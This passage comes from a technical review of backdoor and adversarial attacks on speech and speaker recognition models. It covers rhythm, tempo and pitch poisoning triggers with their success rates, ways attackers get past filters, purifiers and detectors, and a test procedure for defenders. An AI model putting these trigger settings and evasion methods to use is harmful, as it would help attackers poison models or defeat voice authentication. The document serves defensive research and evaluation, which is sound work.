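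Their method, Random Spectrogram Rhythm Transformation, first finds the active speech in a clip by its energy. It then lengthens or shortens that part of the spectrogram. To stretch it, the program picks a share γ of the frames at random and repeats each one σ times, so that T frames become

T(1 + γσ)

To squeeze it, the program goes through the frames at regular intervals of φ, blends each selected frame with the next and drops the extra one, leaving about

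T(1 − 1/φ)

A neural vocoder, a network that turns spectrograms into sound, produces the new waveform. Finally, the program adds silence at both ends to restore the clip's original length.

The random choice of frames can make the timing uneven, but it has no effect at the settings used for the main results. Stretching to twice the length repeats every frame and squeezing to half the length merges every pair, so both change the tempo uniformly.

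Yao and colleagues tested the trigger with four networks for recognizing spoken commands and three for recognizing emotion in speech. The table covers both stretching and squeezing.

| Data | Poisoned clips | Success rate | Change in accuracy on clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands, version 1 | 150–200 | 99.9–100% | 0.5–0.7 points |
| Speech Commands, version 2 | 250–300 | 99.1–100% | 1.0–1.5 points |
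| ESD (emotion) | 200–250 | 99.3–99.9% | 1.1–1.6 points |
| IEMOCAP (emotion) | 150–200 | 97.3–99.2% | 1.0–1.2 points |

The paper's clip counts are more reliable than its percentages. Yao and colleagues equate 50 clips with 0.22% of the data in one place and 500 clips with about 1% in another, which can't both be right for the same dataset. If they trained only on the ten target words of version 1 (about 23,700 clips), 150 to 200 clips are roughly 0.6% to 0.8% of the data.

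Smaller changes of tempo needed more poisoned data. With 50 poisoned clips, stretching the audio to 1.5 times its original length succeeded 87% of the time, but stretching it to 1.2 times succeeded only 11% of the time. The smaller stretch reached 87% with 200 clips.

The networks may have learned other cues besides rhythm. Unlike the clean clips, every poisoned clip had passed through a vocoder and had pure silence at its ends. Detectors of generated music can pick up traces of a decoder, so a command recogniser might too. But the clips at 1.2 times the length had the same side effects and gave a weak result, which suggests that the side effects weren't enough on their own. Yao and colleagues don't report a proper control, which would poison the data with clips that had gone through the vocoder and received the same silence but kept their original rhythm.

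### Playback speed in speaker recognition

In *Speed Master*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler trigger against two speaker recognisers, RawNet3 and ECAPA-TDNN. They slowed recordings to 0.8 times normal speed, either by playing them back more slowly, which lowered the pitch by almost four semitones, or by time-stretching them without changing the pitch. Both versions of the attack succeeded about 99% of the time and reduced accuracy on clean speech by no more than 0.7 points.

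Speaker recognisers normally make little use of tempo, but these results show that they can learn to use it when it predicts the training labels. Tempo alone was harder to learn than tempo and pitch together. Ye and colleagues poisoned 2% of the data for the constant-pitch version, compared with 0.6% for the version that also changed pitch. When they sped the speech up by only 10% at constant pitch, the success rate fell below 90%. As with the vocoder, some of what the networks learned could have been faults left by the stretching program.

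The constant-pitch trigger also worked through a loudspeaker. Ye and colleagues added simulated room echoes and noise during training, then played 100 clips in a conference room and recorded them. The attack had a 90% success rate on both networks.

Other groups have reproduced the basic result. In *GDBack*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) poisoned 5% of their data and tested three speaker recognisers on two datasets. The success rate was 93% to 99.9% for slow playback and at least 99.8% for the pitch trigger from the 2023 study.

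### Who listened

Yao and colleagues call their trigger imperceptible, but they tested it with three programs on 500 clips, not with listeners. A speaker verifier classified the altered and original clips as the same person in 98.7% of cases for one version of the rhythm trigger and 97.6% for the other. A speech transcriber got 1.05% and 1.25% of the words wrong, respectively. PESQ, a program that estimates speech quality, gave the two versions scores of 2.37 and 2.25, compared with 2.43 for clean speech.

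The first two tests show that the voice and words survived, but neither program is designed to detect odd timing. Yao and colleagues didn't measure speech rate, which would be the obvious way to look for this trigger. They also didn't run a pitch tracker on the pitch-boosted clips, so their main argument against pitch triggers remains untested. A tracker might not help much in a collection with thousands of speakers, because a voice at 200 Hz could be a man's shifted upwards or a woman's unaltered voice.

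The PESQ scores are hard to interpret because Yao and colleagues don't explain what reference they used to get a score of only 2.43 for clean speech. PESQ normally compares a recording with a clean reference, and a clean clip compared with itself should score near the top of the scale, around 4.5.

Ye and colleagues also relied on programs to rate audio quality. Of 1,000 clips, 925 scored above 3 out of 5 on NISQA before alteration, 845 after slow playback and 886 after time-stretching. They say that speed changes are unlikely to arouse suspicion, but didn't test this.

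In the 2023 pitch study, ten listeners judged whether five clips from each attack sounded natural, and they accepted 98% of the pitch-boosted clips and all of the voice-converted ones. Five clips is a small sample, however, and Xiong and colleagues found much worse quality when they recreated the pitch trigger on three-second recordings. Those recordings averaged 1.85 on NISQA, compared with 4.07 for clean speech. On UTMOS, another automatic quality scale, they averaged 1.29 against 4.08, and no clip scored above 3. The recreated trigger may have been cruder, or the faults may be less obvious in a one-second command. Quality predictors can also misjudge altered pitch. Even so, the 98% acceptance rate may not hold for longer speech.

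*Modulation-Based Backdoors* (2026), by Cai, Zhang and colleagues, reports a larger listening test. Its triggers make a voice's frequency or loudness fluctuate slowly. Thirty volunteers judged five clips of each kind and called 90.6% of the frequency-modulated ones and 96.6% of the loudness-modulated ones natural, compared with 100% of the clean ones. The frequency trigger may not be a pitch trigger, because the paper also describes it as multiplying the waveform by a slow wave, which would mainly change loudness.

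None of these studies asked people to listen to speech with a rhythm or tempo trigger.

### Detecting and removing triggers

Pitch and timing triggers are hard to filter out because they affect the whole voice. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) removes triggers by masking parts of the spectrogram, assuming that the trigger and the speech mostly occupy different regions. A voice that has been slowed or raised in pitch has no separate region to mask. In the 2023 study, clips without the inserted tone still activated the full pitch backdoor 65% of the time on the ten-word set and 71% on the thirty-word set.

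Cai and colleagues weakened the pitch and voice-conversion backdoors by retraining the model on a tenth of the clean training data, but both still succeeded more than 45% of the time. Pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean speech hardly activates, lowered attack success and ordinary accuracy by about the same amount. It worked better in *EmoBack* (2024), which used sad or neutral delivery as the trigger and reports that attack success fell by up to 40%.

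The most promising detector is *STEP* (2026), by Wang, Chen and colleagues, which needs only the labels a model returns. It first mixes the suspicious clip with other speech. This often changes the label of an ordinary clip, but a clip with a strong trigger tends to keep its label. It then applies 11 milder changes to the suspicious clip, including noise, echo and altered speed. An ordinary clip usually keeps its label through these, but a fragile trigger may stop working. A program trained only on clean clips flags unusual patterns in either test.

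The detector's AUC was 0.973 for the pitch trigger and 0.977 for emotional delivery, with equal error rates of 8.5% and 6.8%. These are good research results, but the detector could raise many false alarms in use. If 10 of 10,000 clips carried the pitch trigger, it would catch about nine and flag around 850 clean clips. Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than the attackers needed, and a lightly poisoned model might behave differently. They didn't test rhythm or speed triggers.

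### Would re-timing help?

None of these studies shows whether re-timing the input disables a rhythm trigger. Yao and colleagues did not test such a defence, and Ye and colleagues tried pruning, filters, noise reduction and an older detector, but not tempo changes. Wang and colleagues included speed changes among their 11 probes but did not report the effect of those changes separately.

Re-timing the audio could in principle remove the trigger. If the trigger is speech slowed to 0.8 times normal speed, playing it at 1.25 times speed restores the original pace. But the defender doesn't know the trigger's speed or which clips carry it. Slowing every input to 0.8 times its speed would put the trigger into innocent speech and set off the backdoor. Faults from the attacker's processing would also remain after re-timing, so a network that had learned them might still respond.

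It would help to know how closely the test speed must match the speed used in poisoning. Xiong and colleagues tested how exact the match must be for their own trigger, a filter that slightly delays some frequencies. Moving the filter's centre from 4,000 to 3,500 Hz cut the success rate from 98.7% to 0.9%. If tempo triggers were equally specific, a small random change of speed might disable them. If they responded to any slow speech, that defence would fail, and some naturally slow speakers might set them off by accident.

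An operator could also check a model for a backdoor before deploying it by playing ordinary test clips at several speeds and pitches and counting the wrong answers. A clean model might make more mistakes on altered speech, but a backdoored one should repeatedly give the same wrong label when the alteration matches the trigger. This audit follows from how the attacks work, though none of the studies tried it.

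It wouldn't find a trigger that involves no alteration. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech transcribers to produce a false transcript whenever one chosen person spoke in their natural voice. Their attacker controls the model's final training rather than only supplying data. With two minutes of the target's real speech, plus cloned speech, the attack succeeded on 90.2% of new recordings with one transcriber and 97.0% with another. Further training on clean speech removed the backdoor. Disguising the speaker's voice before transcription made the backdoor activate less often, but an attacker who expected that defence could get around it.

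## Filtering, detecting and retraining against altered pitch and rhythm

Researchers have designed most defences against adversarial audio to counter faint noise and have tested them on little else. Duan and colleagues discuss defences in an appendix to their 2023 paper but report no experiments on them. They argue that down-sampling, quantisation and low-pass filtering may work against noise but can't easily remove background sounds, many of which share the frequencies of speech. Although they don't say so, the same argument applies to a pitch-shifted copy of the speech.

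### What a filter can remove

A low-pass filter set at 4 kHz keeps frequencies below 4 kHz and removes most of the higher ones. If a noise perturbation is strongest between 7 and 8 kHz, the filter removes nearly all of it, and the speech remains easy to understand.

Raising a 120 Hz voice by 25 semitones puts its first three harmonics near 509, 1,017 and 1,526 Hz, and the first seven stay below the filter's 4 kHz cutoff. The filter removes everything that was above about 944 Hz in the original, but a formant at 500 Hz, where much of a vowel's energy lies, moves to about 2,119 Hz and passes through. If the attacker lowers the voice by 25 semitones instead, the whole copy lies below 1,890 Hz and the filter removes nothing. Down-sampling from 16,000 to 8,000 samples per second has much the same effect as the filter, since the lower rate can't represent frequencies above 4,000 Hz.

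Quantisation rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Samples in a 16-bit recording range from −32,768 to 32,767, so a noise attack limited to 0.002 of full scale changes each one by at most 65. If the defender rounds to multiples of 512, the noise changes the rounded value of at most about one sample in eight. A pitch-shifted copy 15 decibels below the speech is much larger than this noise. Where the speech peaks at 16,384, the copy peaks at about 2,900, or nearly six steps, so rounding makes it coarser but does not remove it.

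If the attacker submits only a re-timed recording or a sentence re-spoken by SMACK, the audio contains no second sound to remove, so any filter acts equally on the disguise and the speech.

### Twenty-two transformations, seven attacks

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tested these defences and many others. They enrolled ten people on an older statistical recogniser and attacked 1,000 recordings, counting any wrong name as a success for the attacker. The table shows how often the recogniser still gave the right name. PGD is a white-box noise attack, run here for 100 steps. The Kenansville attack breaks the speech into components and drops the weakest ones.

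| Transformation | Clean speech | PGD | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Low-pass filter | 96.9% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Down-sampling | 91.8% | 0.2% | 20.2% |
| Quantisation | 86.8% | 67.2% | 31.7% |
| Added random noise | 89.2% | 81.2% | 40.6% |
| Median smoothing | 83.9% | 24.5% | 41.8% |
| AMR speech compression | 96.8% | 15.9% | 22.9% |
| Feature compression | 94.0% | 20.8% | 26.7% |

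The low-pass filter did nothing against PGD, so noise concentrated at 7 to 8 kHz is an unusually easy case for filtering. A gradient-based attack puts energy at whatever frequencies affect the model, including those of speech. All 22 transformations helped against FakeBob, which stops searching as soon as a clip succeeds. Its clips therefore lie close to the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can push them back across. PGD keeps going after it succeeds, so its examples are harder to undo.

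Kenansville is the closest of the seven attacks to pitch and rhythm manipulation, because it alters the speech itself instead of searching for a small noise. None of the 22 transformations raised accuracy above 42% against it. The similarity is limited, though, because Kenansville leaves pitch and timing alone. Its perturbations were also only 8.7 decibels quieter than the speech, compared with about 31 for PGD, and some of its clips may have lost the information that identified the speaker.

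Chen and colleagues then let the attacker take the defence into account. This is easy with a low-pass filter, because the attacker can compute the gradient through it. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker applies it when testing a clip but ignores it when working out which way to change the samples. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

Most of the transformations stopped working against these adaptive attacks. Constant-bit-rate compression was an exception in the white-box tests. It shifts the audio slightly in time, so attackers get a misleading gradient if they assume it leaves the audio unchanged. Chen and colleagues expect that a better approximation could break it. Random transformations still worked against attackers who could only query the system, because the same clip gets a different score each time.

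An attacker who alters pitch or tempo hardly needs these techniques. The grid search in the 2023 experiments covered at most 510 versions of a sentence and used no gradient, so an attacker can run every version through the defence and keep one that still works. SMACK tests its trials on the target system, so its search already takes into account any filter installed there.

### Purification with noise and codecs

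Newer defences try to clean the recording before it reaches the recogniser. One method, AudioPure, adds random noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy audio into clean audio. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* that adding the noise accounts for most of the improvement. A noise attack had raised the equal error rate of the speaker verification model ECAPA-TDNN from 1.25% to 69.35%. AudioPure lowered it to 3.85%, and adding noise without removing it lowered it to 4.05%.

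Both versions roughly doubled the error rate on clean speech, to 2.9% and 2.8%. Bai and colleagues therefore trained a network to generate noise suited to each recording. This kept the clean error rate to 1.75% and took about 14 milliseconds per second of audio. A slightly stronger setting cut FakeBob's success rate from 76.6% to 2.4%.

All the attacks in that study added noise, on average at least 25 decibels below the speech and mostly more than 30. Noise this faint works only if its sample values are precise, so a little extra noise disrupts it. At 15 decibels below the speech, a pitch-shifted copy has about 32 times the energy of noise at 30 decibels below, and the attacker can't tune it sample by sample. Masking the copy would probably take enough noise to damage ordinary recognition.

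A speech-enhancement program that removes the sound of running water or traffic seems better suited to background carriers. It might keep a pitch-shifted copy of the speech, because the copy has harmonics and pauses like any other voice. None of these defence studies tested enhancement on either carrier.

Another approach is to pass the audio through a neural codec, a network that compresses each short frame into a series of entries from learned codebooks. The first entry gives a rough version of the frame, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error. When it uses only a few codebooks, the codec discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation.

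In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested audio codecs as a defence for speech recognisers. A PGD attack raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.3% to 38.5%. The neural codec Mimi reduced it to 8.9%, while MP3 compression reduced it only to 19.6%. With a second recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, MP3 did more harm than the attack, raising the word error rate from 10.1% with no defence to 17.5%.

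An intermediate number of codebooks seemed to work best, but the advantage largely disappeared when Prescott and colleagues used an attack that approximated the codec's choices with a smooth function. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that goes further by building the perturbation inside a codec's internal representation, which compression preserves.

Pitch and tempo changes start with a similar advantage. A good codec is meant to reproduce the pitch and timing of any sound people can hear, so it should preserve an altered pitch as faithfully as an ordinary one. However, these codec studies tested only optimised perturbations, not pitch-shifted or re-timed speech.

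### Shifting the pitch or tempo of every input

A defender could also change the pitch or tempo of incoming speech, in the hope of spoiling a carefully tuned perturbation. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FraudWhistler*, tested both changes among 15 kinds of distortion, using PGD noise against ECAPA-TDNN. They first measured how far a distortion T lowers a clip's similarity to the enrolled voice e:

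drop(x) = S(x, e) − S(T(x), e)

They then subtracted the drop for a genuine clip from the drop for an adversarial one. A large positive gap means the distortion damages adversarial clips much more than genuine ones, which makes the adversarial clips easy to spot.

| Distortion | Gap, ordinary attack | Gap, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Pitch shift | 0.42 | −0.06 |
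| Tempo change | 0.34 | −0.18 |

Both changes exposed ordinary noise attacks but failed once the attacker included them in the search. The negative gaps mean the adversarial clips had become more stable than genuine speech. Pitch shifting made processing about 37 times slower, although a faster program might reduce the delay. Wang and colleagues left both changes out of their final system.

Each setting was chosen in advance, so the test doesn't show whether a random shift would be harder to overcome. An attacker could average over random shifts, as with other random defences, but would probably need a stronger perturbation.

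Random pitch shifts seem less likely to work against altered speech. If the attacker mixes in a copy two semitones above the voice, lowering the whole recording by one semitone leaves the copy two semitones above the voice. If the attacker instead raises the whole recording by two semitones, a random shift of up to one semitone leaves it between one and three semitones too high. A larger random shift could undo more of the change, but it would also make genuine speakers sound less like their enrolled voices. Tests by Zheng and colleagues show how much harm very large shifts would do.

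### Two detectors that missed SMACK

Detection aims to identify tampered recordings without altering them. SMACK tests two detectors, one for adversarial examples and one for synthetic speech.

The first checks temporal consistency by transcribing the opening part of a clip on its own and comparing the result with the same part of the full transcript. Ordinary speech gives much the same words both times. In a noise attack, the search usually adjusts the perturbation for the complete clip, so the opening part alone often doesn't produce the same false words.

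The developers tested it on 100 SMACK clips and 100 noise-based clips made from the same original recordings, with the same false transcripts. It separated the noise-based clips from the originals with an AUC of 0.92, but its AUC for the SMACK clips was only 0.534, which is compatible with guessing at this sample size.

A likely reason is that SMACK changes how individual words sound. If a shortened vowel makes the recogniser output "bit" for "beat", it will probably do so with or without the next word. Both transcripts then contain the same mistake, so the detector detects no inconsistency.

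The synthetic-speech detector labelled 113 of 120 SMACK clips (94.2%) as genuine. SMACK's developers suggest this is because their clips come from manipulating real speech and contain fewer artefacts than noise attacks. But SMACK generates the entire waveform, which should leave traces that a good detector of synthetic speech could find. The detector was trained on older synthetic speech and may not have recognised the traces of SMACK's generator. The developers also resampled the clips to suit the detector, which could have removed some of those traces.

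The paper doesn't report how the detector handled clips from the same generator with ordinary prosody. If it passed 94% of those too, the unusual prosody didn't help the clips evade detection. Either way, an operator can't rely on this detector to catch SMACK.

### Looking for unstable scores

FraudWhistler relies on the observation that noise-based adversarial examples tend to lose their effect when the audio changes slightly. It makes eight altered versions of each clip using added noise, echo, quantisation, compression, and the removal of short stretches or narrow frequency bands. The recogniser scores every version, and FraudWhistler records how far each score moves from the original, along with the variance, range, mean and maximum of these changes. A classifier then flags unusual patterns. It is trained only on genuine speech, so it isn't tied to one way of generating attacks.

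Wang and colleagues tested FraudWhistler on five noise attacks. In speaker verification, the system resisted 16.6% of the attacks without FraudWhistler and 97.6% with it. Across verification and the two identification tasks, the defended system resisted an average of 98.7%, which includes attacks that would have failed anyway. The detector itself flagged 86% to 94% of the adversarial clips.

Adding the detector raised the number of genuine recordings rejected in verification from 1 to 17 out of 300. The published processing overhead of 3.4 milliseconds covers making the altered versions and classifying the results, but doesn't seem to include running the recogniser on eight more clips. At 179 milliseconds each, that would add about 1.4 seconds unless the system processed them together.

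An adaptive attacker can search for a perturbation that survives all the distortions. This worked about 75% of the time when the perturbation was less than 15 decibels quieter than the speech. Wang and colleagues argue that people would notice such a clip. They asked 31 volunteers to judge 60 clips each. As the perturbations got louder, FraudWhistler caught fewer and the volunteers caught more. At the loudness where the two were equally accurate, both scored 84%, which Wang and colleagues give as the worst case.

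That reasoning depends on listeners treating what they hear as a sign of tampering. Hiss 15 decibels below a voice is suspicious, but the sound of a brook at the same level may not be. The 84% therefore doesn't apply to an attack that relies on disguise.

Altered speech might also avoid the detector without any adaptation. If raising someone's pitch moves the voice towards another speaker's, a little echo or quantisation should lower the score by about as much as it would for a genuine clip, because there is no delicate pattern to break. On the other hand, the faults that a pitch shifter leaves behind could make the scores unusually sensitive to further processing. Running FraudWhistler on existing feature-twisted clips would be a fairly easy way to find out.

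### Looking for unnatural prosody

Since these attacks change pitch and rhythm, a defender might look for implausible values of both. In *Pitch Imperfect*, Warren, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) built a detector of synthetic speech from six measurements: the mean and standard deviation of both the fundamental frequency and the harmonics-to-noise ratio, plus jitter and shimmer. Jitter is the small variation in length between one cycle of the voice and the next, and shimmer is the small variation in strength.

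The detector was 93% accurate on a standard collection of real and synthetic speech, but labelling every clip "synthetic" would have been 96% accurate, because 96% of the test clips were synthetic. The equal error rate of 24.7% is more informative. At that threshold, the detector would wrongly flag about a quarter of real speakers. Four reference detectors had equal error rates between 22% and 26% on the same data, so measuring prosody worked about as well as their methods.

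Warren and colleagues report that their detector is much more resistant to attack. They added faint noise that reduced the best reference detector's accuracy to 0.7% but hardly affected their own. However, they had optimised the noise against the reference detector. They argue that a gradient attack can't work on theirs because its pitch tracker isn't differentiable. But an attacker can change the prosody directly without using a gradient, as SMACK does, and Warren and colleagues didn't test that kind of attack.

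The design has several limits against altered pitch and rhythm. None of the six measurements covers speech rate or syllable length, so slower or faster speech could easily go undetected. A uniform pitch shift changes the mean frequency but leaves jitter the same in proportion to each cycle, and the new mean may be normal for another person. The tracker searches between 75 and 500 Hz, so it can't follow a 120 Hz voice shifted by 25 semitones in either direction. If the attacker mixes in a quiet copy, the tracker will mostly follow the louder original.

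Adding speech rate would close one of these gaps, but the central problem would still be that people's voices vary widely. Warren and colleagues warn that their detector may misclassify people who speak in a monotone or have a speech disorder. A system that has earlier recordings of the speaker could compare their pitch and pace with the new clip's, at the risk of rejecting someone who is tired, ill or upset. An impersonator would then have to match the speaker's usual pitch and pace as well as get a passing score from the recogniser.

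### Retraining the recogniser

Adversarial training makes adversarial examples from the training data and teaches the model to label them correctly. It looks for the model parameters that minimise the average, over all training clips, of

max J(x + d, y), with d in the set D

Here y is the true label, J is the model's loss, and D is the set of perturbations the defender has planned for. If D contains only faint noise, there is no particular reason to expect the training to help against a voice with altered pitch or rhythm.

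Chen and colleagues tested retraining on a neural recogniser that identifies 251 speakers. Training on PGD examples raised its accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 0% to 53.8%, but also raised its error rate on clean speech from 0.9% to 4.3%. The training didn't help against the Kenansville attack. The recogniser named the right speaker in 0.03% of those clips, or one in 2,887, both before and after. Adding Kenansville examples to the training didn't help either, and significantly reduced accuracy on clean speech.

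Combining the training with feature compression gave better results. Feature compression groups similar frames and replaces each group with its average. The grouping starts from a random choice of frames, so the outcome varies. Accuracy was 97.8% on clean speech, 85.5% under the PGD attack and 39.9% under the Kenansville attack.

The 85.5% accuracy came from a test against an adaptive attack, which Chen and colleagues then tuned more carefully. On 1,000 clips, accuracy fell to 60.6%, compared with 47.0% for adversarial training alone. The attacker also had to run the model 27,500 times for each clip instead of 100. Better attack settings can lower a defence's measured accuracy by about 25 points, so early results deserve some suspicion.

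Duan and colleagues propose including many carriers and auditory features in adversarial training, but they did not test this. Training against SMACK would be slow because each attack on a speaker recogniser takes an average of 525 seconds. At that rate, one machine would need about 156 days to make a single example from each of the 25,652 training recordings in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Adversarial training normally generates fresh examples as the model changes, which would multiply that time. SMACK's developers say a defender would first need an efficient white-box version of the attack.

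Plain pitch and tempo changes take much less computation to generate, and retraining on them has helped detectors of synthetic audio. Such retraining is riskier for a speaker recogniser, because pitch helps it tell people apart, and training it to treat every shifted copy as the same person teaches it to rely less on pitch. Two speakers with similar vocal tracts but different pitch could then become harder to distinguish. The defender would need to measure this with real impostors, particularly people whose voices differ mainly in pitch.

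### Checking for a live voice

Liveness checks look for physical differences between sound from a human vocal tract and sound from a loudspeaker. They don't depend on the kind of carrier, so they could in principle stop a noise attack, a pitch-shifted clip or a SMACK sentence played to a smart speaker. Both Chen and colleagues and SMACK's developers consider these checks promising, but neither group tested one.

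A liveness check doesn't help a service that accepts audio files, because the attacker can upload a clip without playing it. It may also reject legitimate users who speak through a loudspeaker, such as people with speech-generating devices. An attacker could try speaking in person while a nearby device plays only the background carrier. The clip would then contain a live voice, but the carrier would have to work without exactly matching the recorded sentence. The operator would need to test whether the check detects any loudspeaker in the room or only one that produces the speech.

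### A test procedure for defenders

An evaluator can cover the main possibilities with a moderate number of carriers if each has a control for the side effects of processing. The settings below are starting points. For a smart speaker, the evaluator should also play the clips through a loudspeaker at several distances, because the attacks are weaker from farther away.

| Altered audio | Settings to include | Control |
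|---|---|---|
| Optimised noise | At least three levels | Random noise at the same levels |
| Whole recording shifted in pitch | 1, 2, 5 and 12 semitones up and down, with formants moved and with formants preserved | Recording shifted away and back |
| Whole recording re-timed | 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.25 times normal speed, at constant pitch | Recording stretched and restored |
| Pitch-shifted copy added to speech | The same shifts and 25 semitones, at 10, 15 and 20 decibels below the speech | Unshifted copy at the same levels |
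| Pitch-shifted background sound | Several sounds, at the same shifts and levels | Same sounds at their original pitch |
| Re-spoken sentence | Deliveries found by the attack | Ordinary delivery from the same generator |

The evaluator also needs the original, unaltered recordings to measure how often the system accepts strangers without an attack. It helps to report separately how often the system accepts the clip as a chosen target and how often it fails to recognise the true speaker, because a defence may reduce one error and leave the other unchanged.

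Next, the evaluator should compare defences at settings where the carriers sound about equally bad. Decibels don't measure this adequately, and published predictors of listener ratings are unreliable for changes they weren't trained on. Instead, a small panel of listeners can rate each carrier at several settings. One group should compare each test clip with the original, and another should hear only the test clip and say whether anything seems wrong. The second group should also hear unaltered clips, to show how often people report a fault that isn't there. For shifted voices, listeners should also say whether they still recognise the speaker.

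The test should assume that the attacker knows about the defence. For pitch and tempo, the evaluator can run the full grid with the defence on and record both the attacker's best setting for each clip and the average over all settings. If the defence is random, each candidate needs several trials. The number of attempts allowed also matters, because an attack that gets through 5% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time. For noise attacks, the evaluator needs the gradient methods that Chen and colleagues used, tuned until further effort no longer improves the result.

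Finally, the evaluator should measure the loss on clean speech after choosing a new threshold. If a filter lowers every score by 0.05 and the threshold stays at 0.60, the effect is the same as raising the threshold to 0.65 without the filter. The system now rejects an adversarial clip that originally scored 0.63, but it also rejects a genuine user who scored 0.64. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should set the threshold separately with and without the defence, so that both systems reject the same share of genuine users, and then compare how many attacks get through. The genuine recordings should include people with high, low, slow and monotonous voices, since a defence against altered pitch and rhythm is most likely to reject them.
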